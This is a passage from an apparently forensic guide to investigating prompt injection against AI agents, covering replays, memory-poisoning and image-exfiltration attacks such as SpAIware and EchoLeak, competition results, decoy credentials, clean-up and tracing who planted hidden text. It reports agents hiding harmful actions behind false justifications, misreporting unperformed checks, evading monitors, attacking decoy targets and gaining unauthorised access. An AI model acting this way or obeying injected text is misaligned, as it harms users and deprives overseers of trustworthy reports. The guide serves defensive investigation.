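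Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily that can happen. They saved 24 states of a simulated agent environment in which tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, and saving that too removed every difference. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often such a fault would change an agent's decisions. It does show that replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original session, so they need to be compared with it. In the invoice case, that means checking the unchanged replays against calls 18 to 48.

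The model's maker may also have updated or withdrawn it since the session. A replay on a newer version measures that version's behaviour, and it may ignore an injection that worked on the original, so failing to reproduce the action doesn't rule out the text as the cause. If the session is likely to matter in a dispute, the replays should happen while the original version is still available.

A live web page may have changed too, so the stand-in should return the page exactly as the trace recorded it. If the trace kept only part of the page, the investigator can't be sure the test uses the same text the agent read.

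Attackers can also write injections designed to evade tracing. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several texts so that none has much influence alone, or practise against the stand-in model if its identity is known. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker with full knowledge of AttriGuard and many attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences tested. AttnTrace and PromptLocate also withstood attacks designed by their own developers, though outside attackers may find better ones. To avoid missing a divided instruction, the investigator can remove all the text from one sender or site at once, and split it up only if the action disappears.

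## When the records show no harm

Suppose the investigator in the invented invoice case checks the twelve colleagues' assistants and finds only ordinary tool calls. All twelve assistants had read the email whose hidden text probably made the first assistant open the payroll file. Their clean records are some evidence that they ignored the text, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the records would have shown a successful attack.

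### Harm that leaves few signs

An agent's answer can hide what it did. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, but another customer's review contains an instruction disguised as a platform policy. In a successful attack, the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted the five-star one. A trace with the tool call's full arguments would show the one-star rating, but a log with only the tool's name would show just that the assistant posted a review, as the user asked.

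The harmful call in that example also resembles the task, so only its arguments give it away.

If an injection only distorts the agent's summary, for example by making it recommend a link the attacker chose, the records may show no harmful tool call. The investigator can then find the harm only if both the sources and the agent's answer still exist.

Records can also have gaps, as in the cases of Copilot's audit log and the ShadowLeak attack.

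Records may appear clean because nobody has examined them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing existing transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. These weren't prompt injections, but an injection could go unnoticed in old transcripts in the same way.

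### Instructions that wait for a later session

An agent can read an instruction, do nothing harmful that day and act on it weeks later. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack called SpAIware on the ChatGPT app for Mac. A malicious web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT added an invisible image to its answers, and the image's address carried the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server.

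Someone who checked only the session in which ChatGPT read the page would have found one memory write and no leak. The leaks happened in later sessions, which didn't contain the page. OpenAI blocked the leak through images that month, in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, but Rehberger warned that untrusted content could still plant memories.

An instruction can also depend on a trigger within a session. Participants in a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues used conditional instructions in about 10,000 attempts, 3.2% of which succeeded. One example told a coding agent to run a malicious command once the user said that keys had been added to a settings file. If the user never says that, the instruction is still dangerous even though the records show no harm. An investigator should therefore read the hidden text for conditions, then check whether any session met them.

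### Data that leaves inside an image request

When an answer contains an image, the user's browser usually fetches it automatically. The agent makes no tool call, so a review of tool calls can miss data leaked through that request.

The security firm Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, in June 2025. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions in it. When the user later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included data from those documents. The page's security policy allowed images only from approved sites, so the attack used a Microsoft Teams address. A Teams service then forwarded the image request to the attacker's server, without the user having to click anything.

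Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. It gave the flaw the public identifier CVE-2025-32711.

A company's network log of such an attack would show the browser contacting Microsoft, which is routine traffic. The best evidence would be the raw text of Copilot's answer, which contains the image's full address. An investigator should search the saved answers for image and link addresses, because the user's screen may show a broken image or nothing.

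### How often attacks succeed and stay hidden

The largest test of concealment so far is a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Participants submitted 67,634 of the attempts for judging after seeing the agent's response.

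The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shop's database, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The published attack success rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

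Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded:

- The tool judge was ordinary code. It checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by matching a tool call's name and arguments with the target.
- The prompt judge was a language model. It scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and each score had to clear a threshold of 7.

Both judges applied in 32 scenarios, only the tool judge in seven, and only the prompt judge in two.

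The prompt judge's criteria always included concealment. An answer failed if it mentioned suspicious content, questioned the instruction or asked the user for confirmation. It could also fail if the agent complied but sounded uncertain about following a comment in a file. Some scenarios also required a false justification, such as describing a destructive command as routine maintenance.

This hides the harmful action from the user, who sees the answer, but not necessarily from an investigator with the trace. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, code could find the harmful action in the agent's behaviour. But that code was written to look for that exact action, and an investigator usually doesn't know which action to look for.

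The competition's rates are not real-world frequencies. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also had some makers switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they didn't test attacks that develop over several turns. The 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

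In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post for Gray Swan, which sells testing and monitoring tools, Dziemian (2026) argues that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That would follow only if many of those inputs contained attacks. The number of harmless inputs doesn't matter to someone investigating a known attack, because the agent has already read a malicious one.

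### Results for 2026 models

The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better. Makers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several cards use a later Gray Swan benchmark, which measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. The competition's rates count single attempts, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

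| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from its card for Opus 5. The rate on a single attempt was 0.2%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

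The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are based on 1,810 attacks from this year's competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table with different results, probably because the two companies used different attacks or settings. A difference of a few points between models from different cards therefore means little.

The rates also depend heavily on the agent's task and safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than larger Claude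 models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it controlled a computer through the screen.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of its own measurements. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An investigator therefore needs to know exactly which model the agent was running.

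These benchmark figures are averages over many attacks, so they don't give the chance that a particular agent obeyed a particular email. That email may be much more or much less effective than the average attack. Replays of the actual session are better evidence.

### Whether agents report their own compromise

An honest agent would tell its user that it had followed an injected instruction, and the competition gives some evidence on how often agents do. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Among the cases where Claude models took the harmful action, the answer passed in 41.9% for Haiku 4.5, 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5.

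A compromised agent often gave an answer with no useful warning. The other answers weren't all confessions, because an answer could also fail by sounding hesitant or omitting a false justification that the scenario required.

About 44% of injection attempts told the agent to act without mentioning what it did, and 3.0% of those succeeded, close to the overall rate. Others gave the agent a harmless answer to repeat word for word.

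Agents also give false accounts of their work when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks that tend to produce misleading final answers, such as a report of a check that never took place. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the agent's search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, the results don't show how often agents mislead users in normal use, but Astra does seem more honest than Sol.

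The model's written reasoning may be no better a source than its answer. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to.

An agent's admission that it followed the hidden text gives the investigator a good lead to check against the logs. A denial is very weak evidence, and so is a claim that the agent noticed the text and ignored it.

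### The chance that a clean record is wrong

The value of a clean record depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance, estimated before anyone looks at the records, that the agent obeyed the text. Let c be the coverage, the chance that the records would show it if the agent did obey.

An agent that obeyed leaves a clean record with probability 1 − c. If there are no false alarms, an agent that didn't obey always leaves one. A clean record therefore comes up with probability

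p(1 − c) + (1 − p) = 1 − pc

and the chance that the agent obeyed despite the clean record is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

With perfect coverage, clean records reduce the probability of harm to zero. The probability stays at p, its value before the check, if there is no coverage, so the investigator has learned nothing. False alarms would make the probability after the check slightly higher, because fewer agents that did nothing wrong would have clean records.

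To estimate coverage, the investigator can have a colleague stage harmful actions in a test account, such as a web fetch with data in the address, a memory write and a summary with a wrong figure, and then look for them using only the kinds of record available for the real session. Finding 16 of 20 would suggest a coverage of 0.8, though with so few trials the true value could be from about 0.58 to 0.92. The staged actions should match what the hidden text asks for. If it asks for a distorted summary and nobody kept the summary, coverage is close to zero however good the mail logs are.

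### Twelve clean records

In the invented invoice case, the first assistant read the payroll file in 14 of 20 replays with the hidden text. The twelve colleagues had asked their assistants for other things, so the investigator replayed each of their sessions five times. No assistant followed the hidden text in any of those 60 replays.

That doesn't make p zero. The rule of three, which also applied to the sample of cleared tool calls, gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and a coverage of 0.8, the chance that one assistant obeyed despite its clean record is

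0.05 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.0104

and the chance that at least one of the twelve did is

1 − (1 − 0.0104)^12 ≈ 0.12

| Coverage | One assistant obeyed | At least one of twelve obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0% | About 12% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | About 35% |
| 0 (no records) | 5.0% | About 46% |

Coverage of 0.3 might describe logs that record tool names but not arguments. Checking such logs lowers the chance of a missed attack from 46% to 35%, which is a poor basis for telling twelve people that their data is safe. These figures are cautious because they use 5% for p, the highest value that fits the replays well.

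The 5% is also an average across sessions. Five clean replays of one session leave an upper bound of about 45% on the risk for that session, so most of the total risk could come from a single unusual request. The investigator should run extra replays for the colleagues whose requests were most like the first user's.

The last column of the table assumes that the twelve assistants are independent, which is doubtful when they all run the same model and read the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, although only a small percentage of all attempts had worked the first time. Whether an attack succeeds seems to depend largely on the particular combination of text and model.

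The results for Opus 4.8 support the same conclusion. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 7.2% of the time. The reported figure was 5.5%, which suggests that successes cluster in some scenarios. Using different models would give only partial independence, because attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models in 44% to 81% of tests.

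In the extreme case, all twelve assistants behave identically and their records share the same gap. With a coverage of 0.8, the chance that any of them obeyed would be 1.0% instead of 12%, but if one had obeyed, all twelve would have. The real figure is probably between the two. If one of the twelve turns out to have obeyed, the investigator should be much more suspicious of the other eleven.

### Decoy credentials

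Some organisations plant decoy credentials, or honeytokens, which are fake passwords or access tokens that open nothing and have no legitimate use. They save each one where an intruder might search, such as in a file called "supplier portal logins", and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert can record the time and IP address of the attempt.

An alert is strong evidence that someone has found the decoy, but it doesn't prove that a prompt injection exposed it. A curious employee or another intruder could have tried it, or an agent might have tried it without any attacker. OpenAI put decoy targets near some very hard hacking exercises and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with production safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

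The absence of an alarm proves much less, because several things have to happen before a decoy raises one. Suppose an agent that obeyed the hidden text would have a 50% chance of reading the decoy and then an 80% chance of sending it out, and the attacker would have a 30% chance of trying it by now. The decoy would then catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12% of successful attacks. Putting p = 0.05 and c = 0.12 into the formula gives 4.4%, only slightly below the original 5%.

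If a decoy credential has triggered no alert, that means only that nobody has yet tried it where the alert could detect it. The attacker may be waiting, or may have wanted payroll data and ignored the passwords. A decoy planted after the incident can't reveal earlier leaks, but it may help catch a poisoned memory note that is still active.

### Four verdicts

"No evidence of harm" can describe both a thorough search of complete records and a quick look at almost nothing. Four separate verdicts avoid this confusion:

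- **Harm confirmed.** Evidence from outside the agent's own account shows the damage, such as a sent message in the mail server's log or an altered bank detail in the accounts system.
- **Harm probable.** The agent did something unauthorised that fits the hidden text, but part of the chain is missing. An example is a web fetch with a long query string that nobody can decode.
- **None found, with coverage stated.** The investigator checked records that would probably have shown the harm, and lists what they could have missed.
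- **Cannot tell.** The necessary records have expired, never existed or couldn't have shown the kind of harm that the text asked for.

Each verdict applies to one agent and one kind of harm. In the invoice case, the first assistant did read the payroll file without authorisation, but the verdict on a payroll leak is "harm probable" until someone decodes the query string. Eleven colleagues' assistants might each get "none found, coverage about 0.8". If the twelfth assistant's trace has expired, its verdict is "cannot tell", regardless of the verdicts on the others.

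Each verdict calls for different work:

| | Harm confirmed | Harm probable | None found | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Replace the agent's own, and every password or token it could read | The same | Replace the agent's own | Replace everything it could read |
| Memory | Restore a copy from before the exposure point | The same | Read every note added or changed since then, and delete any that nobody can explain | Restore an older copy, or start with an empty memory |
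| Changed records | Undo the unauthorised changes and correct any work that relied on them | Compare every change since the exposure point with a trusted source | Check payments, bank details and permissions | Use version histories and backups to find changes, then check them all |
| Later monitoring | Watch for the attacker's addresses and for use of the leaked data | The same, until new evidence settles the verdict | Watch the account and the next sessions for a few weeks | Watch for longer, with better logging |
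| Restart | After the repair, with approval for every outgoing action | The same | After a test, with normal permissions | With fewer permissions, once logging works |

A finding of "cannot tell" calls for nearly the same response as "harm probable", because missing records don't make an attack less likely. If an agent with poor logging had access to a hundred passwords, for example, someone may have to change all of them. The amount of work this can take is a good reason to improve logging and narrow access before the next incident.

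### Cleaning up and restarting the agent

The clean-up should start with the agent's memory and any scheduled tasks, then move to its settings and connected tools, and finish with new credentials. If someone issues new credentials while a poisoned note is still in memory, the agent may leak those too. The investigator's copies should stay untouched throughout.

Deleting one suspicious note may not be enough, because the agent could have rewritten older notes or saved the same instruction in different words. Comparing the whole memory with a copy from before the exposure point will show both kinds of change. If no such copy exists, starting with an empty memory is safer than judging each note by its wording.

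Undoing changes in other systems takes more care. Restoring an entire database to its state at 09:00 would also erase a day of other people's legitimate work. It is usually better to reverse the agent's changes individually, then look for anything that depended on them. For example, if the assistant's summary gave a false bank account, correcting the summary won't recall a payment someone has already made.

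Something has to change before the agent restarts, or the same email could work again. The administrator can move the email out of the agent's reach, strip hidden text from incoming mail, switch to a model that is more resistant to prompt injection, or remove tools the job doesn't need. For example, an accounts assistant that only summarises invoices doesn't need to fetch unknown web addresses.

Having an agent ask for a person's approval before risky actions also helps, though how much depends on the model. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, a policy on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. It cut Astra's already lower rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. Those tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the results may not show how well approval stops an injection.

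The repaired agent should be tested on the original email again, with stand-ins replacing its real tools. If it ignored the malicious instructions in 60 replays out of 60, the upper bound on its chance of obeying them would be about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 replays without a failure. In the invoice case, the first assistant could return with access to mail and invoice files but not the web, and a person would approve each outgoing message. The eleven assistants with good records could resume normal work after their own tests, while the twelfth would stay restricted until its logging works.

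## Working out who placed the text

In the invented invoice case, the hidden text arrived in an email from a known supplier, which makes the supplier the obvious suspect. But the supplier may know nothing about it. An investigator may have four different parties to identify:

- the author, who wrote the text
- the account that sent or posted it
- the owner of the mailbox or website it came from
- whoever gains if an agent obeys it

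One person can fill all four roles. But if someone hides an instruction in a product review, the shop owns the page, a customer's account posted the text, and a rival seller may have written it.

Mail programs display the sender's address and browsers display the site's, so the name people see is usually that of the email account or website's owner. The owner is often a victim too, because attackers have good reason to use that name. Readers and filters trust a supplier they know, and an established website already has visitors.

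Benefiting from the text is also weak evidence of having placed it. Search Engine Journal describes a legal filing with tiny white text instructing AI models to agree with the filing. The side that filed it would benefit, but that doesn't show which of the people who handled the document added the text.

### Email headers

The raw email that responders saved in the first hour includes its headers, lines of technical information that most mail programs hide. An email has two sender addresses. People see the From address, while mail servers return undeliverable mail to the envelope address. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as when a company sends invoices through a billing service.

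The investigator can check the headers in this order:

1. Received lines. Each server that handles a message adds a line at the top, with the time and the server it got the message from. A sender can put false lines in the message before sending it, so the investigator starts at the top and works down to the line their own organisation's server added when it accepted the message from outside. The IP address in that line is reliable. The lines below it are only as trustworthy as the servers that supposedly wrote them. If the sender uses a large mail provider, the IP address will probably be the provider's and won't show who was logged in.

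2. SPF. A domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the IP address that delivered the message is on the list for the envelope address's domain. A pass shows that the server had permission to send for that domain, but it doesn't cover the From address or the content. A fail is weak evidence of forgery, because ordinary forwarding can cause one.

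3. DKIM. The sender's mail system signs a hash of the message body, along with some of the headers, using a private key. The receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. A pass shows that a system with the domain's key signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since. The signature's d= field contains the signing domain, which may differ from the one in the From address. If there is an l= field, the signature may cover only the first part of the body, and someone could have added text at the end without breaking it.

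4. DMARC. This check passes if SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the From address. A pass makes it unlikely that an outsider forged that exact domain. It doesn't cover the display name, and an attacker who registers a lookalike domain can pass all three checks with it. If only SPF passed, nothing shows that the content stayed the same on the way.

The receiving server normally records the three results in a header called Authentication-Results. Senders can add a fake one, so investigators should rely only on the header added by their own server. A DKIM signature checked again months later may fail simply because the domain has replaced its key.

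None of these checks can identify the person who wrote the message.

### The supplier's email

In the invented invoice case, DKIM passes for the supplier's domain, and the signature covers the whole body. This rules out a simple forgery, in which an outsider sends mail from another server under the supplier's name. The hidden text was already in the email when the supplier's mail system signed it. That leaves three main explanations:

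| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hijacked the mailbox | A login from an unfamiliar place, a new forwarding rule, or a message the employee doesn't remember sending | The supplier |
| A dishonest employee added the text | A draft with the hidden text on the employee's own device, and no sign of another login | The supplier |
| The text came from a quoted message | The hidden text is inside the quoted part, and an earlier email contains it too | The investigator, at least in part |

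The investigator should check the quoted part first, since this needs only the raw email. People reply to and forward messages without seeing hidden text, so the text can pass through several honest companies. If the supplier was replying to an email from the investigator's own company, the investigator has to search that company's sent mail next.

The investigator should also look at the supplier's other recent emails. If all of them contain the hidden text, it probably comes from a shared template or signature. If only this one does, that fits any of the three explanations in the table.

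### Checking a web page

Site operators place most of the injected text on the web, but many injections come from other people. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 sites. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in material that others supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

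Counting by site gives a different split, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. Operators were responsible on 179 of the 285 sites (63%), users on 81 (28%) and suppliers of material on 25 (9%). These figures are a better starting point for someone investigating a single site, and they suggest a more than one in three chance that the text came from someone other than the operator. The split could differ for malicious text alone, since many of these injections were not attacks.

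The first check is to compare the page's source with what a browser displays. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments and metadata. More than half of the site operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page. A browser's "view source" window doesn't show these headers, so the investigator needs its developer tools. Someone with control of the server probably placed an instruction found in a header, whereas any visitor could have left one in a comment field.

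The page's source can also lack text that the agent read, because a script can add it after the page loads. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a page with a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review adverts. A script decoded some of the text and added it to the page after a delay. The investigator should view the page on an isolated computer and compare it with the copy in the agent's trace, since a site can also show agents different content than it shows people.

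Archived copies of the page can narrow down when the text appeared. If the text is missing from a copy saved on 1 March and present in one from 20 March, the owner needs to find out who changed the page, or which plugin updated, between those dates.

If the text is in a review, comment or job posting, the platform can look up the account that posted it. The account may be stolen, so its owner may not be the person who placed the text.

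Advertisements and third-party scripts can put text on a page without changing any of the owner's files. *The prompt injection hidden in my client's site*, a forum post, describes two injections in code loaded by an outdated third-party plugin. The account is unconfirmed, but the mechanism is common. The investigator can test for it by turning off each outside script in turn and reloading a saved copy of the page.

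Searching for the same wording on other sites shows how far the text has spread, but matching wording is poor evidence of a common author. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates made up 95% of the injections across all their sources. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security firm Forcepoint, Sewani takes shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, but people also copy each other. Eric Bailey proposed adding to every post on his blog a hidden line telling AI models to print the word "cabbage" a hundred thousand times, and Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* describes another site owner taking up the idea.

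### Following the money

Destination addresses and payment accounts are usually better leads than wording, because an attacker who wants data or money has to specify where to send it. In one of the payment scams Zscaler found, a site posed as documentation for a Python package. Hidden instructions directed agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, either by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether to a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the site on an agent with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of those models.

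Zscaler then found a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a site of this kind. One of the ten sites was a running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had listed as a separate case. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, so they may have come from earlier attacks. These links are good evidence that one person or group runs all ten sites, but they don't identify the operator. The payment company should know who opened the card account, but will normally tell only the authorities.

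Names on the page are very weak evidence of who placed the text. Zscaler found an imitation of the cryptocurrency service DeBank, and its metadata gave the real DeBank's domain as the publisher.

In the invoice case, the best lead of this kind is the unknown address that the assistant fetched with a 1,900-character query string. The investigator can look up the domain's registration records without opening the address. The records may show when the domain was registered and through which company. Many owners hide their names in these records, but a domain registered a few days before the email would still be suspicious.

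### Instructions inside links

Sometimes the text is only in the link to a page. In a March 2026 example from Microsoft, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. After the #, the link contains an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. The news site never receives that part of the link, so its owner has nothing to remove, and checking the page's source, scripts and archived copies would turn up nothing.

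The investigator has to trace the link instead, starting with the email, chat message or web page where the analyst found it. The investigator can then apply the email checks to the message containing the link, and search the company's mail for the words after the # to find other recipients. Microsoft presents this case as hypothetical, but it is based on HashJack, a technique researchers have demonstrated. When suspect text appears in the trace but not on the page, the full link is the first place to look.

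Companies have used links in another way to get assistants to recommend them. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and law. Most of these links were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

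An instruction planted in a link to an AI assistant reaches the model as the user's own message, so someone reading the trace could easily think the user typed it. Microsoft suggests searching mail, chat and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite".

Every case involved a real business, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free software package and website plugins, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means trying to rank higher in search results.) A toolmaker who has never heard of the company may therefore have written the wording, and the company may have installed the plugin without reading the prompt.

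### What scans of the web have found

Google and Forcepoint describe the people who placed the text very differently. They published their findings in the same week of April 2026, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted.

Google searched Common Crawl, which saves two to three billion pages a month, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to classify each match as part of the page's normal content or out of place, and people reviewed the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases that attackers use. Khodayari and colleagues had a similar problem and rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches.

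Google sorted most of the remaining text into six categories:

- harmless pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone
- helpful guidance, such as asking for extra context in a summary
- search optimisation, which promotes a business over its rivals
- deterring AI agents, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading
- exfiltration
- destruction, such as commands to delete the user's files

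Google counted the last two as malicious, and found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Most of the authors seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. The search would have missed attackers who used unusual wording, and most social media, which Common Crawl leaves out.

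Figures from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, sound more alarming but don't contradict Google's view of the people who place such text. Data destruction was the aim of 14.2% of the cases Unit 42 detected, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. The company rates severity by the harm the text would cause if it worked, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if the writer meant it as a joke.

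Sewani calls the person behind each of Forcepoint's ten cases an attacker, which is probably wrong for some of them. In one case, hidden text says that the copyright owner has forbidden the AI to answer and allows it only to write a poem about corn. According to Firecrawl, a company that sells web-scraping tools, the security engineer Ben Tasker put that text on his own site. Hackread reported Forcepoint's findings under the headline *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*. Someone who relied on that headline could wrongly accuse a site owner of hacking because of text he added to his own site.

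Another of the ten cases is harder to judge. Hidden text tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Sewani takes the exact amount and instructions as signs of a serious attempt at fraud. Unit 42 found the same text on two sites, and one of them has the same name as the PayPal account. That site's owner therefore probably controls the account, but this doesn't show whether the owner expected any agent to pay.

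### Telling an attack from an advert or a joke

These findings suggest five kinds of intent, which the investigator can usually tell apart by what the text asks for and where it appears.

| Kind | Usual signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Asks for data, money or damage, often with a working destination | Zscaler's $3 licence |
| Advertising | Asks the assistant to recommend, cite or remember a business | The "Summarize with AI" buttons |
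| Deterrence | Tells AI models to leave, or wastes their time | Bailey's "cabbage" line |
| Prank | Asks for something silly that benefits nobody | Google's change of tone |
| Teaching material | Quotes an injection and explains it | Security articles |

Injections are commonly used as deterrents. Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 meant to detect AI visitors, compared with about 1,500 meant to improve someone's reputation.

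Bailey explains in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* that he wanted such a line because AI companies had copied his writing without permission, and he didn't think they would respect the file that sites normally use to ask crawlers to stay away. He hoped to make copying expensive, and perhaps to crash the model. Unit 42 lists his site among its cases, with the number of cabbages now at five million.

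Whether the text is hidden is a poor guide to intent. Bailey hid his line so that it wouldn't bother human readers, including those who use screen readers. But one of Forcepoint's cases was a visible command to delete files, and 37.8% of the injections Unit 42 found were visible text.

Text written for an innocent purpose can still cause harm. An agent could delete files because a prankster's text told it to, or follow an example in a security article that nobody meant as an instruction. Unit 42 begins its article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. The organisation should therefore base its internal response on what the agent did, and consider intent mainly when deciding whether to accuse anyone.

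### How sure to be before naming someone

A wrong accusation can damage an innocent supplier or site owner and give the real attacker time. Four levels of confidence are enough for most reports:

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nothing connects the text to a particular party | An instruction in a link that many people have forwarded |
| Possible | One connection, such as owning the page or gaining from the text | A company that an anonymous review tells assistants to recommend |
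| Probable | Two or more independent connections, with the main alternatives checked and found unlikely | The group behind Zscaler's ten sites |
| Confirmed | Records of who made the change or sent the message, or a credible admission that fits the text | Bailey's "cabbage" line |

The connections have to be independent. Hackread's article repeats Forcepoint's findings, so it adds no evidence. SPF and DKIM passes on one email aren't independent either, since an email sent from a hijacked mailbox would pass both.

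Each of the four parties needs its own confidence level. In the invoice case, the email is confirmed to have come from the supplier's mail system. The employee whose name is on it is only a possible author, since a hijacker could have used the mailbox or the text could have come from a quoted message. If the hidden text contains the unknown web address, whoever controls that address would probably gain from the attack, but they haven't been identified. A fair statement for now would be: "The supplier's mail system sent the email containing the hidden text. We don't know who wrote that text."

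## Telling the sender or site owner

An investigator who traces the hidden text to a mailbox or website has to decide whether to tell the owner. If the owner didn't plant the text, they can remove it and warn other people who received it. But telling an owner who did plant it would reveal that someone has found it.

### Deciding whether to write

The main reason to write to site owners is that they rarely discover a break-in themselves. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of more than 600 people who ran hacked websites. Only 6% had found the problem by monitoring their site, while 49% saw a browser warning when they tried to visit it and 35% heard from someone else. Hosting companies don't reliably tell owners either. In a test the paper also cites, researchers simulated attacks on their own websites at 22 hosting companies, and only one company contacted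 them within 25 days. Owners are probably even less likely to notice hidden text aimed at AI agents.

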